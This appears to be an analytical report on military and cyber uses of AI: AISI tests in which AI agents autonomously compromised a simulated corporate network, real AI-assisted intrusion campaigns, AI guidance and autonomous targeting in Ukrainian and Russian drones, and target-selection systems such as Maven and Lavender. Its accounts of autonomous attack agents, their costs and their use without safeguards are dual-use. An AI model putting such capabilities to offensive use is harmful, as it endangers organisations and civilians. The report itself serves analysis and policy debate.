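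*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes an agent that started on a Kali Linux machine with a network connection but no login. Its only guidance was its objective, to recover the password hash of the research group's main administrator, which would give it control of the group's Windows machines.

AISI tested three OpenAI models. The last column of the table divides $10,000 by the median cost of a success.

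| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost | Successes for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 | about 23 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | about 59 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of infrastructure problems. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

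Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence of reliability, but a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still do this about one time in twenty. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is more surprising, since that model nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, yet never solved Zero Energy. The two models look close on individual tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent in simulated network attacks and 85 per cent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent in both.

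Compounding probably explains only part of this. A model that is only slightly less reliable at each step should still succeed occasionally. A switch from never succeeding to always succeeding more likely means that the older model met an obstacle it could not get past. This fits AISI's account that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

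The figure of 59 successes for $10,000 refers to breaking into the same simulated network 59 times, with computing priced as ordinary model use. A criminal would attack different networks, some of them much harder, and would also pay for failed attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeded and each attempt cost $168, $10,000 would buy about six break-ins at $1,680 each, which is still cheap if even one victim pays a ransom. Time is not much of a constraint, because although 59 attacks of median length would take about 38 days one after another, an attacker can run several copies of the agent at once.

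### What the test left out

AISI ran the models without the safeguards that are meant to stop public users from getting help with cyberattacks. The results therefore help show what an attacker could do after stealing a model or getting round its safeguards, but not what somebody with an ordinary OpenAI account could do.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this less reassuring. They trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) cites AISI's reporting of a shorter lag, four to six months, and says the NCSC expects open models to be about as capable as the Astra models during 2027.

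A misconfigured router also gave the agents an unintended advantage, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no credentials, so most of the work remained, but the runs provide little evidence of how well they would have broken in. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins. Real networks also have careless users and forgotten old servers, which would often make an attacker's job easier.

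OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber risk depends on what counts as "hardened". A model gets the rating if it can, without human help, develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. AISI thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models, but Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be right, because a network that follows many good practices but has Credential Guard off and a faulty router is not fully hardened. Many real companies' networks would not be fully hardened either.

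The most important thing missing from AISI's test was a defender. Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but no human or AI was there to investigate an alert and cut off the intruder, so AISI did not test stealth. The best available evidence on stealth comes from Irregular. It scored GPT-6 Astra at 52 per cent on evading detection, about the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent, even though Astra was better at attacking.

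The risk that the defender will stop an attack also compounds with each step. Suppose each step after entry has a 5 per cent chance of provoking a response that ends the attack. An agent that needs 20 more steps would then finish only 36 per cent of the time, even if it made no technical mistakes. At 10 per cent per step, this falls to 12 per cent. Moving slowly might help the attacker, since a slow intruder can look more like an ordinary employee, but it also gives the defender more time.

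Organisations vary greatly in whether they respond to security alerts. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a 2026 exercise in which human testers from CISA broke into a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly isolated the testers, but the government organisation failed to act on its alerts. An AI agent that set off many alerts would probably have done well against the government organisation too.

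Some of the test's limits may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models might do better with more money to spend, better surrounding software or a person steering them. The institute also did not test how useful the models would be as assistants to a human attacker, which is how many real attackers use them.

### Recorded attacks

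Anthropic disclosed the best-known case in November 2025. According to a summary by the security company Darktrace, attackers had used Anthropic's AI to run an espionage campaign from start to finish, allegedly with minimal human involvement. People presumably still decided whom to spy on and what to do with the secrets. In November 2026, Google also reported an automated attack.

The consultancy Booz Allen treats the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the moment when a model carried out every stage of a cyberattack outside a laboratory, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

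TrendAI's investigation of the Japanese attacks shows more clearly how people and AI divide the work. TrendAI examined three servers that attackers had left exposed, with their tools, target lists and command histories still on them. The attackers had used AI in very different ways, and TrendAI found no evidence that the same people were behind all three.

The most automated operation ran for a short period in October 2026 on CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool for testing network security. It divided the work among 44 agents, which covered everything from reconnaissance and exploitation to copying data and writing reports. It could also produce fake login pages in Japanese. The human operator contributed much less, and the platform generated the reports on each target through its own process, not from the operator's notes.

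TrendAI counted at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, that were targets of "validation activity", meaning checks on whether a weakness was real. This is not a count of successful break-ins. The number of agents is also a poor measure of their skill, because 44 agents could be one model with 44 sets of instructions. TrendAI does not know which models the attackers used.

A person led a 24-day campaign in August and September, using a language model to speed up planning and write tools. The attacker got into a mapping server that still had its default password and took land records, Windows credentials and emails. The attacker also targeted AI platforms, apparently to obtain large amounts of computing for running models cheaply.

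An experienced operator ran at least six further campaigns between January and October, using AI only to develop tools and scripts. The operator used published vulnerabilities and credentials found in configuration files to attack network equipment such as VPN devices, which let employees connect to an organization's network from outside.

The Hacker News describes actual theft only in the human-led campaign, which was far less automated than the one with 44 agents. Three servers are too small and unusual a sample to show that human-led attacks work better. These attackers were careless enough to leave their own servers open to investigators, and more careful ones may be using AI more effectively without anyone having found their logs.

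AI also lets novices attempt cyberattacks they couldn't attempt before. RAND notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can write and run attack scripts on demand. Some people without technical skills may find it daunting to install, but a chatbot can help them. By contrast, AI mostly saved time for the operator with six campaigns, who already had the ability to attack.

### From "incremental" to "step change"

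Participants at a July 2025 roundtable described attackers' use of AI as "incremental", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk*. Britain's NCSC similarly judged that year that AI would almost certainly continue to make "elements" of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient, which is a smaller role than running whole attacks.

By December 2026 the NCSC was much more alarmed. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations. KBY Technologies quotes the agency as saying it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that do not meet its security standards. The NCSC thinks any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out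 of date, and wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. However, it does not take Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and it thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks.

The roundtable assessed what attackers had done, while the December warning is mainly about what models can do. The agency's assessments of attackers' behaviour have changed less. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), published in November as part of its annual review, says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He attributed this to old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit at scale, and denied that AI had created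 new ways to attack.

At that point the rise was still a forecast. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that software makers were fixing record numbers of flaws, but experts had not seen a matching increase in exploitation. So "incremental" may have remained a fair description of most attackers' use of AI well into 2026, even though the models had improved enormously.

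One reason for the delay could be that attackers had little need for better tools. Even hackers with links to governments often get in through flaws for which a patch already exists. The NCSC expects AI to make such attacks easier. By 2028, it thinks attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI. It also considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by then. The agency regards China as best placed to use AI against such targets, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

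The agency's own staff differ on the balance between attack and defence. In September Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow faster than automated defences because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This fits Lohn's point about reliability, since a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network causes the disruption an attacker would want. Two months later, the annual review said defenders would keep a structural advantage because they own the environment, can monitor and change it, and decide what behaviour is acceptable in it.

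Both could be right, because owning a network helps only if someone uses that control in time. The review warns that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment. Britain has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents inside organisations that will start by detecting and blocking attacks.

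## How AI guides drones and missiles

AI on board a weapon mostly does work that a human pilot would otherwise do by radio. The most common attack drone on the Ukrainian front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target while watching video from its camera. Jamming breaks the radio link by drowning out the drone's signals with noise on the same frequencies, and hills and buildings can also block the signals. When the link is lost, onboard software can navigate, recognise objects, steer the final approach and coordinate several drones, but a drone that does one of these well may be unable to do the others.

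### Navigating without satellites

A drone that receives no satellite signals can estimate its position from a camera, motion sensors and sometimes an altimeter. In visual odometry, software measures how features on the ground shift from one frame to the next and adds up the movements. The autopilot uses the resulting estimate to set a course. Small errors also add up, so if the estimate drifts by 1 per cent of the distance flown, the drone will be 500 metres off after 50 kilometres.

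The drone can correct the drift by comparing its camera images with satellite pictures loaded before launch. Some long-range Ukrainian drones do this, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers. These drones have to cross a strip of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border, often on routes with more than 1,000 waypoints.

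Jamming doesn't affect cameras, but fog, darkness and ground with few distinctive features hinder visual navigation. Drones made by the American company Skydio could at first navigate visually only below 30 metres, because their cameras picked out too little detail from higher up. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres. Some drones use a much cruder method that needs hardly any AI. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has flown out of the jamming.

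### Recognising objects

On a drone, image recognition software labels objects in camera frames, sometimes thermal ones, and follows each object from one frame to the next. According to CSIS, the range at which drones recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre in combat, and 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, distinguishes infantry, tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans, so somebody has to decide which labels count as targets.

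Rain, snow and dense city streets make recognition less reliable, as do the inflatable tanks and other decoys that both armies use. CSIS says AI can identify decoys that fool people, but also lists decoys among the things that confuse recognition software. Both can be true at different times, since the software may learn to reject a type of decoy only after its developers have retrained it on examples.

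Unfamiliar scenes are a harder problem because a system may fail without warning. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how performance can drop sharply when conditions differ from those a system was trained on, even if the difference would seem irrelevant to a person. It gives the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Training on footage from the front helps. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone video from Ukraine to its training library.

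### Steering the last stretch

Terminal guidance takes over after a pilot has chosen a target. CSIS watched a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose module costs $50 to $100 and fits on ordinary FPV drones. The pilot finds a truck in the video and flips a switch, and a red square appears around it. One algorithm then tracks the truck while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. The system takes in the marked part of the picture and each new frame, and sends commands to the motors.

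Portable jammers typically protect the area within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle. A drone that locks on to the vehicle from a kilometre away, while still in contact with its pilot, no longer needs the pilot once it enters the jammed area. At 200 km/h it crosses the last 300 metres in under six seconds. AI guidance also removes the radio link's delay, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds. In that time a truck driving at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

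Jamming can still defeat the drone before the pilot has locked on. After lock-on, the tracker may lose a target that drives behind trees or into smoke. Bohdan, a Ukrainian pilot, told Euromaidan Press that his unit had tried AI targeting, which he called "raw, unfinished tech" that worked badly against vehicles on uneven ground. The VGI-9 is likely to hit a tank somewhere, but it may miss the weak spot where a hit would destroy it.

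Terminal guidance can work without identifying the target. Bondar (2026) explains in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, another CSIS study, that the basic Russian Molniya drone follows whatever moving, high-contrast object the operator has selected, without classifying it as a tank or a car. Another way to resist jamming is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Jammers cannot affect the cable, but its weight reduces the drone's range and payload.

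Guidance also makes pilots easier to train. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes many hours of practice. With guidance, a poor pilot may do better than a skilled one flying by hand.

### Coordinating several craft

Coordination software uses each craft's position, condition and sightings to assign tasks, such as which drone attacks which vehicle. In a true swarm, the craft exchange this information and change their plans together in flight. Drones flying towards the same town on programmed routes are not a swarm. The links between craft in a swarm give an enemy an additional target for jamming.

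True swarms are poorly documented. CSIS found only small-scale experiments on the Ukrainian side. In 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt presented Grom, an aircraft that was supposed to command up to 10 smaller drones and reassign their tasks in flight. Bondar found no public evidence that Russia had ever used such a swarm, and Ukrainian soldiers she interviewed had not seen one. Since Russia readily tries half-finished weapons in combat, she concludes that the swarm never got beyond a concept. The best evidence of something like a swarm comes from another Russian drone, the V2U, which uses visual markings to coordinate in groups. The markings would remove the need for a radio link between the drones, but the drones have to see one another.

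### How the gains multiply

A drone has to reach the target area, find the target and then strike it. The chance of a hit is therefore

P(hit) = P(arrive) × P(find) × P(strike)

where each chance assumes that the drone has got through the stage before. The table uses illustrative numbers. The first drone costs $500 and has no guidance, and the others carry $200 of added electronics.

| Drone | Arrives | Finds target | Strikes it | Hits | Cost per hit |
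|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20% | $2,500 |
| Better navigation only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 36% | $1,940 |
| Better final steering only | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 36% | $1,940 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 65% | $1,080 |

Each improvement alone multiplies hits by 1.8, and both together by 3.24. Guidance makes the drone 40 per cent more expensive but cuts the cost of each hit by 57 per cent. It would stop reducing the cost per hit only if the electronics cost about $1,120, far more than The Fourth Law charges.

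Decoys can remove most of the saving. If half of the objects the guided drone hits are decoys, each real hit costs about $2,160. Pilots also fall for decoys, so a fair comparison depends on whether the software or the pilot is easier to fool.

### Reported hit rates and numbers in use

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, which is close to the model's result. The evidence is agreement among interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, which is weaker than a trial in which similar crews fly similar missions with and without guidance. The study also reports that guided attacks need one or two drones per target, compared with eight or nine otherwise. If one hit is enough, eight or nine drones per target implies a hit rate of about 12 per cent, which is consistent with the 10–20 per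 cent reported without autonomous navigation.

The success rate without guidance varies a good deal. CSIS puts it at 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who gave Reuters the same range for manual drones in 2024 and described it as a decline. Compared with that range, a rate of 70 to 80 per cent with guidance is an improvement of 1.4 to 2.7 times, well below CSIS's headline figure of three to four times.

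Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that his products had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20 to 80 per cent. He sells these products, and he called the results preliminary. The hit rate also depends on what a brigade counts as an attempt. If it counts only flights in which the pilot got close enough to lock on, it leaves out every drone lost on the way. In the table's third row, such a brigade would report a hit rate of 90 per cent, although only 36 per cent of its drones hit anything.

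There is better evidence that AI guidance has spread. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it acquired that year. Breaking Defense (2025) cites Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, and predicts a twelve-fold increase in "killing power". That increase seems much too high, because if half of the same 2 million drones became three to four times as likely to hit, total hits would rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

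In September 2025, the manufacturer Vyriy Drone and The Fourth Law announced mass production of FPV drones with built-in terminal guidance. Azhnyuk expected at the time that most frontline drones would have something similar within six to nine months, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. In July 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) described guidance as widespread on FPV drones and spreading to larger fixed-wing drones, which had been attacking Russian supply convoys since the spring. Because this is a journalist's assessment rather than a count, it does not settle whether Azhnyuk was right.

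The Hornet is a fixed-wing drone from an American company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. This count does not show how many hit their targets. At the $6,000 apiece given in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, 10,000 Hornets would cost $60 million.

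Cheap, simple guidance has evidently spread faster than advanced guidance. On the Russian side, Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya drone has basic homing. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated loitering munition. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 and versions with better optics and satellite links about $5,000, while a Lancet costs around $50,000.

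### Weapons that choose their own targets

A drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon if a pilot chose the target. Autonomous weapons existed before modern AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mention the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radars. The Harpy can find a radar by its transmissions, but a weapon needs image-recognition software to pick out a truck or a gas tank by sight.

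The earliest claim from Ukraine rests on the word of a developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi. In a New Scientist article relayed by Сизов, he describes an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The drones lost contact with their operators after entering a set area, then looked for targets and attacked them. The developers say destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers turned up there afterwards. Ukraine did not adopt the method widely.

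Ukrainian specialists who examined V2U drones from June and July 2025 found modems for mobile networks, so an operator could have been involved. Drones from October and November had no modem or other means of communication, but they carried a small Nvidia computer that could run recognition software. Bondar judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Her caution is reasonable, since a drone without a radio might be flying to fixed coordinates.

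The best-documented case is an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Molniya drone killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, reports that it flew in a group of about six drones, none of which transmitted radio signals. They carried cameras but no antennas for a link to an operator. The drone's computer was unencrypted, and investigators found terrain images on it for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. An operator had apparently chosen the petrol station and left the drone to pick a target there, such as a propane tank.

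It did not reach one. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded close by. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicising Russian abuses. Times reporters photographed computers in the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

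Former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine's forces were also testing AI that selects targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee, another drone from Schmidt's company, as able to work with or without a pilot.

Some other claims of autonomy look weaker on inspection. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the Lancet as a drone that independently identifies its targets, but Bondar found that its targets usually came from a reconnaissance drone and a ground station, with people making the decisions. When the Lancet's maker publicised a hit on a fast Ukrainian sea drone, Ukrainian specialists thought the Lancet's flight path looked as if a person were steering it. The Insider also reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same type of Nvidia computer in a new Russian cruise missile, the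 S-71M. The finding doesn't show whether the computer navigates, recognises targets or does both.

### The case that autonomy is oversold

In 2025 many people who knew the technology well were unimpressed. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argued that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify targets and could not adapt to the battlefield on their own. That October, DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* said full autonomy was years away, partly because so little computing power fits on a small drone. It quoted Bondar, who expected AI to have only "a kind of supportive function" in the near future. The Kyiv Independent compared locking on to a target to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years.

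The camera comparison is fair, but it is a poor guide to military value. In the model, better steering at the end of the flight nearly doubles the number of hits, regardless of how old the technique is.

Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025, left disillusioned, largely because jamming defeated so many drones. Axe thinks he was right at the time but that terminal guidance has since largely solved the problem. That may overstate the progress, since an ordinary FPV drone must still get close enough for its pilot to lock on. Bohdan's complaint about moving vehicles is more outdated, since Hornets have been hitting convoys on the road, although videos of such strikes circulate more readily than videos of misses.

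Six months after the DroneXL quotation, Bondar had changed her assessment and was describing the V2U as a probable case of full autonomy in combat. But in September 2026 УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* still concluded that AI could not completely replace the operator, and a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard speaks of "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

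These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because "full autonomy" can mean two things. The sceptics are still right if it means doing everything a good pilot can. The Zaporizhzhia drone, for example, could not get round a building. But that drone does appear to have been fully autonomous in the sense of selecting and attacking a target without further human action. Three people still died, possibly because it flew poorly.

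### Shooting drones down

Defenders have had to find cheaper weapons as well. Russia's main long-range attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that it launches in the thousands. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said destroying one costs about $10,000, compared with up to $4 million using Patriot missiles, according to RazomUA's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting "Shaheds"*. The saving comes mainly from interceptor drones, which fly into the attacker or explode beside it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026) reports that one model, the P1-Sun, had shot down more than 3,000 Shaheds that year by late April. It also cites a defence ministry adviser who put the average price of an interceptor at up to $3,000.

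Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that interceptors have a 70 per cent kill rate in optimal conditions. At $3,000 each, that comes to about $4,300 per kill. Zelensky's higher figure would cover two or three interceptors per Shahed at RazomUA's price of $3,000 to $5,000, and may be more realistic because conditions are often poor. The Kyiv Independent reported that cloudy weather badly hampered interceptors in autumn 2025, but by February 2026 they accounted for 70 per cent of Shahed intercepts in the Kyiv region, according to Just Security.

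Decoys raise the defender's costs too. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 5,131 launches that month, including 3,065 strike drones, with decoys making up the rest. If defenders cannot tell them apart and spend $10,000 on each one they destroy, they pay about $16,700 for every armed drone. Russia accepts heavy losses. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates that Russia spends about $350,000 on Shaheds for each target struck, roughly a third of the cost with its most economical missile.

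AI has played a small part in these interceptions so far. A New York Times report that JL (2026) reposted in June counts dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November, at a time when interceptors were destroying thousands, so human pilots must have carried out most of the interceptions. The developers aim to cut the time needed to detect and track a Shahed, and more autonomous interceptors could take off automatically when radar spots one.

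Guns are an older defense against drones. Ukraine uses mobile gun teams and automated anti-aircraft guns, whose ammunition is cheap compared with a missile. But a gun has to be close to the drone's route, so the main expense is placing enough guns, crewed or automated, around everything worth attacking.

One jamming transmitter can affect many drones at little extra cost. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* describes Ukraine's growing reliance on electronic warfare to make Shaheds miss, since there are too many to shoot down. Onboard guidance threatens this defence in particular. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian defence minister, told NV in July that fully automated Shaheds were "only a matter of time" (*Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, 2026).

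The AI-equipped Molniya has no control link to jam, and defenders may notice it late because it has a small radar signature and gives off little heat. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that interceptor drones have still destroyed it over Zaporizhzhia. Interceptors have a much smaller price advantage over the Molniya than over a Shahed, and may even cost more than the Molniya does. A basic Molniya costs $300 and its computer a few hundred dollars more, while interceptors cost about $950 to $3,000 in 2025. Saving a petrol station is still worth spending $3,000, but only if an interceptor and its crew are near enough to reach the drone in time.

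## How AI selects targets for commanders

Guidance software helps a drone reach a target that a person has usually already chosen. Armies also use AI decision-support systems to help choose targets. The best-documented one is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to sort drone footage.

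### From sensor data to a proposed target

The system first collects data. Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and documents, and some armies also use hacked cameras. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version in 2024. Ordinary software does much of this work by converting data from one format to another. AI is useful because there is far too much data for people to look at. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images the company collects in a single day.

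Next, the software matches records that describe the same thing. A radar signal, a truck on video and a mobile phone might all belong to one missile crew. Some matching programs learn from examples, and others follow fixed rules about names, places and times. Both kinds reproduce mistakes in the records. For example, they can attribute a previous owner's history to a phone's new owner, or label a building according to an earlier use.

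Image-recognition software then finds objects that are possible targets in satellite pictures or live video, and Maven shows each one in a yellow box. To identify people, software can score how closely a person's records resemble those of known fighters. A commander sets the score above which someone counts as a suspect, and a lower cut-off catches both more fighters and more civilians.

Even an accurate score can produce a list with many errors when fighters are rare. Suppose a territory has a million adults, 30,000 of them fighters, and the software marks 95 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else. The list then contains 28,500 fighters and 9,700 other people, so about a quarter of the names are wrong.

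The system ranks the candidates and proposes some as targets. A person checks that each target is real and lawful, and the chain of command approves or rejects the strike. Maven then suggests which aircraft or unit should attack, comparing the options by distance, fuel and time to strike. This step is more like route planning than what a chatbot does. The user can order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

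Language models have been part of this process since November 2024, when Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders using the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. After an attack, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. A former technology chief of the programme said that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from image recognisers. Language models' mistakes may be harder to notice than those of image recognisers, since a reviewer can see that a yellow box surrounds a tractor but may not know that a fluent summary has left out a report.

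One anonymous official credited image recognition with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude because Anthropic would not drop contract terms restricting the model's use for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Other AI companies have agreed to supply models for classified networks.

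In *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Grand-Clément (2023) points out that governments may find AI less controversial in the early steps of an operation because it is less visible there. Those steps still shape what the person at the end of the process sees.

### The slowest step sets the pace

If every case has to go through every step, the number of cases finished in a day is the capacity of the slowest step:

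N = min(n₁, n₂, …, nₖ)

where each n is the number of cases that one step can handle. Before Maven, the slowest step was often getting the data together. Drew Cukor, the programme's founding director, said analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time on that and 3 per cent on analysis. Software that did all the gathering instantly would make such an analyst about 33 times faster (1 ÷ 0.03). After that, only faster human judgement could speed up the work.

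Suppose the software proposes 100 targets a day, and three officers each work eight hours, spending 20 minutes on each case. They can review 72. If the software proposed 200, the queue would only get longer. At one minute a case, the officers could review up to 1,440, so they would get through all 100 proposals but spend one twentieth of the time on each. If 10 per cent of the proposals are wrong, the officers would have one minute to catch each of the day's 10 errors.

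The harm from cutting a 20-minute review to one minute depends on how many more errors officers would have caught in the longer review. Suppose they catch 80 per cent of errors in 20 minutes but only 20 per cent in one minute, and never reject a correct proposal. With the longer review, they would approve about 66 targets a day, including one or two wrong ones. With the shorter review, they would approve 98, including 8 wrong ones. Strikes would increase by about half, and mistaken strikes more than fivefold.

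But the same three officers could review all 100 cases at 14.4 minutes each, so they don't have to cut reviews to one minute. Five officers could spend the full 20 minutes on each case. A commander who wants more strikes can add reviewers or shorten each review, and the software makes shorter reviews very tempting.

### Israel's systems in Gaza

An Israeli intelligence commander complained in a book, published under a pseudonym, about the "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. He wanted technology to remove it, according to the extract on Progressive Hub.

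Journalists have described three Israeli systems. Habsora, or the Gospel, proposes buildings and other facilities as targets. Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Where's Daddy? tracks those people and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families. An earlier article linked by The Conversation put the output of Israel's AI at 100 bombing targets a day.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the publications +972 and Local Call. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024, the system marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers had broad permission to adopt its lists without checking the underlying intelligence. In an extract in Longreads (2024), one source calls the human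 role a "rubber stamp" and says he usually spent about 20 seconds on a target, checking only that it was a man.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts, but would need about 1,540 shifts at 20 minutes per name.

In a statement that April, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Citing later reporting, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the account of reviews lasting seconds was probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

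That correction changes who is responsible for the errors more than it reduces them. A careful officer can still approve many wrong targets if the commander sets a low standard of proof. Some of the harm also came from decisions unrelated to the software's accuracy. The officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking Hamas member, according to Nordot. Under that rule, civilians could be killed even if the software identified every target correctly.

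### Maven from exercises to the war in Iran

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which started with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold cut in the time needed, but Probasco compares numbers of staff. An officer told C4ISRNET that soldiers could now pass on a target in under a minute.

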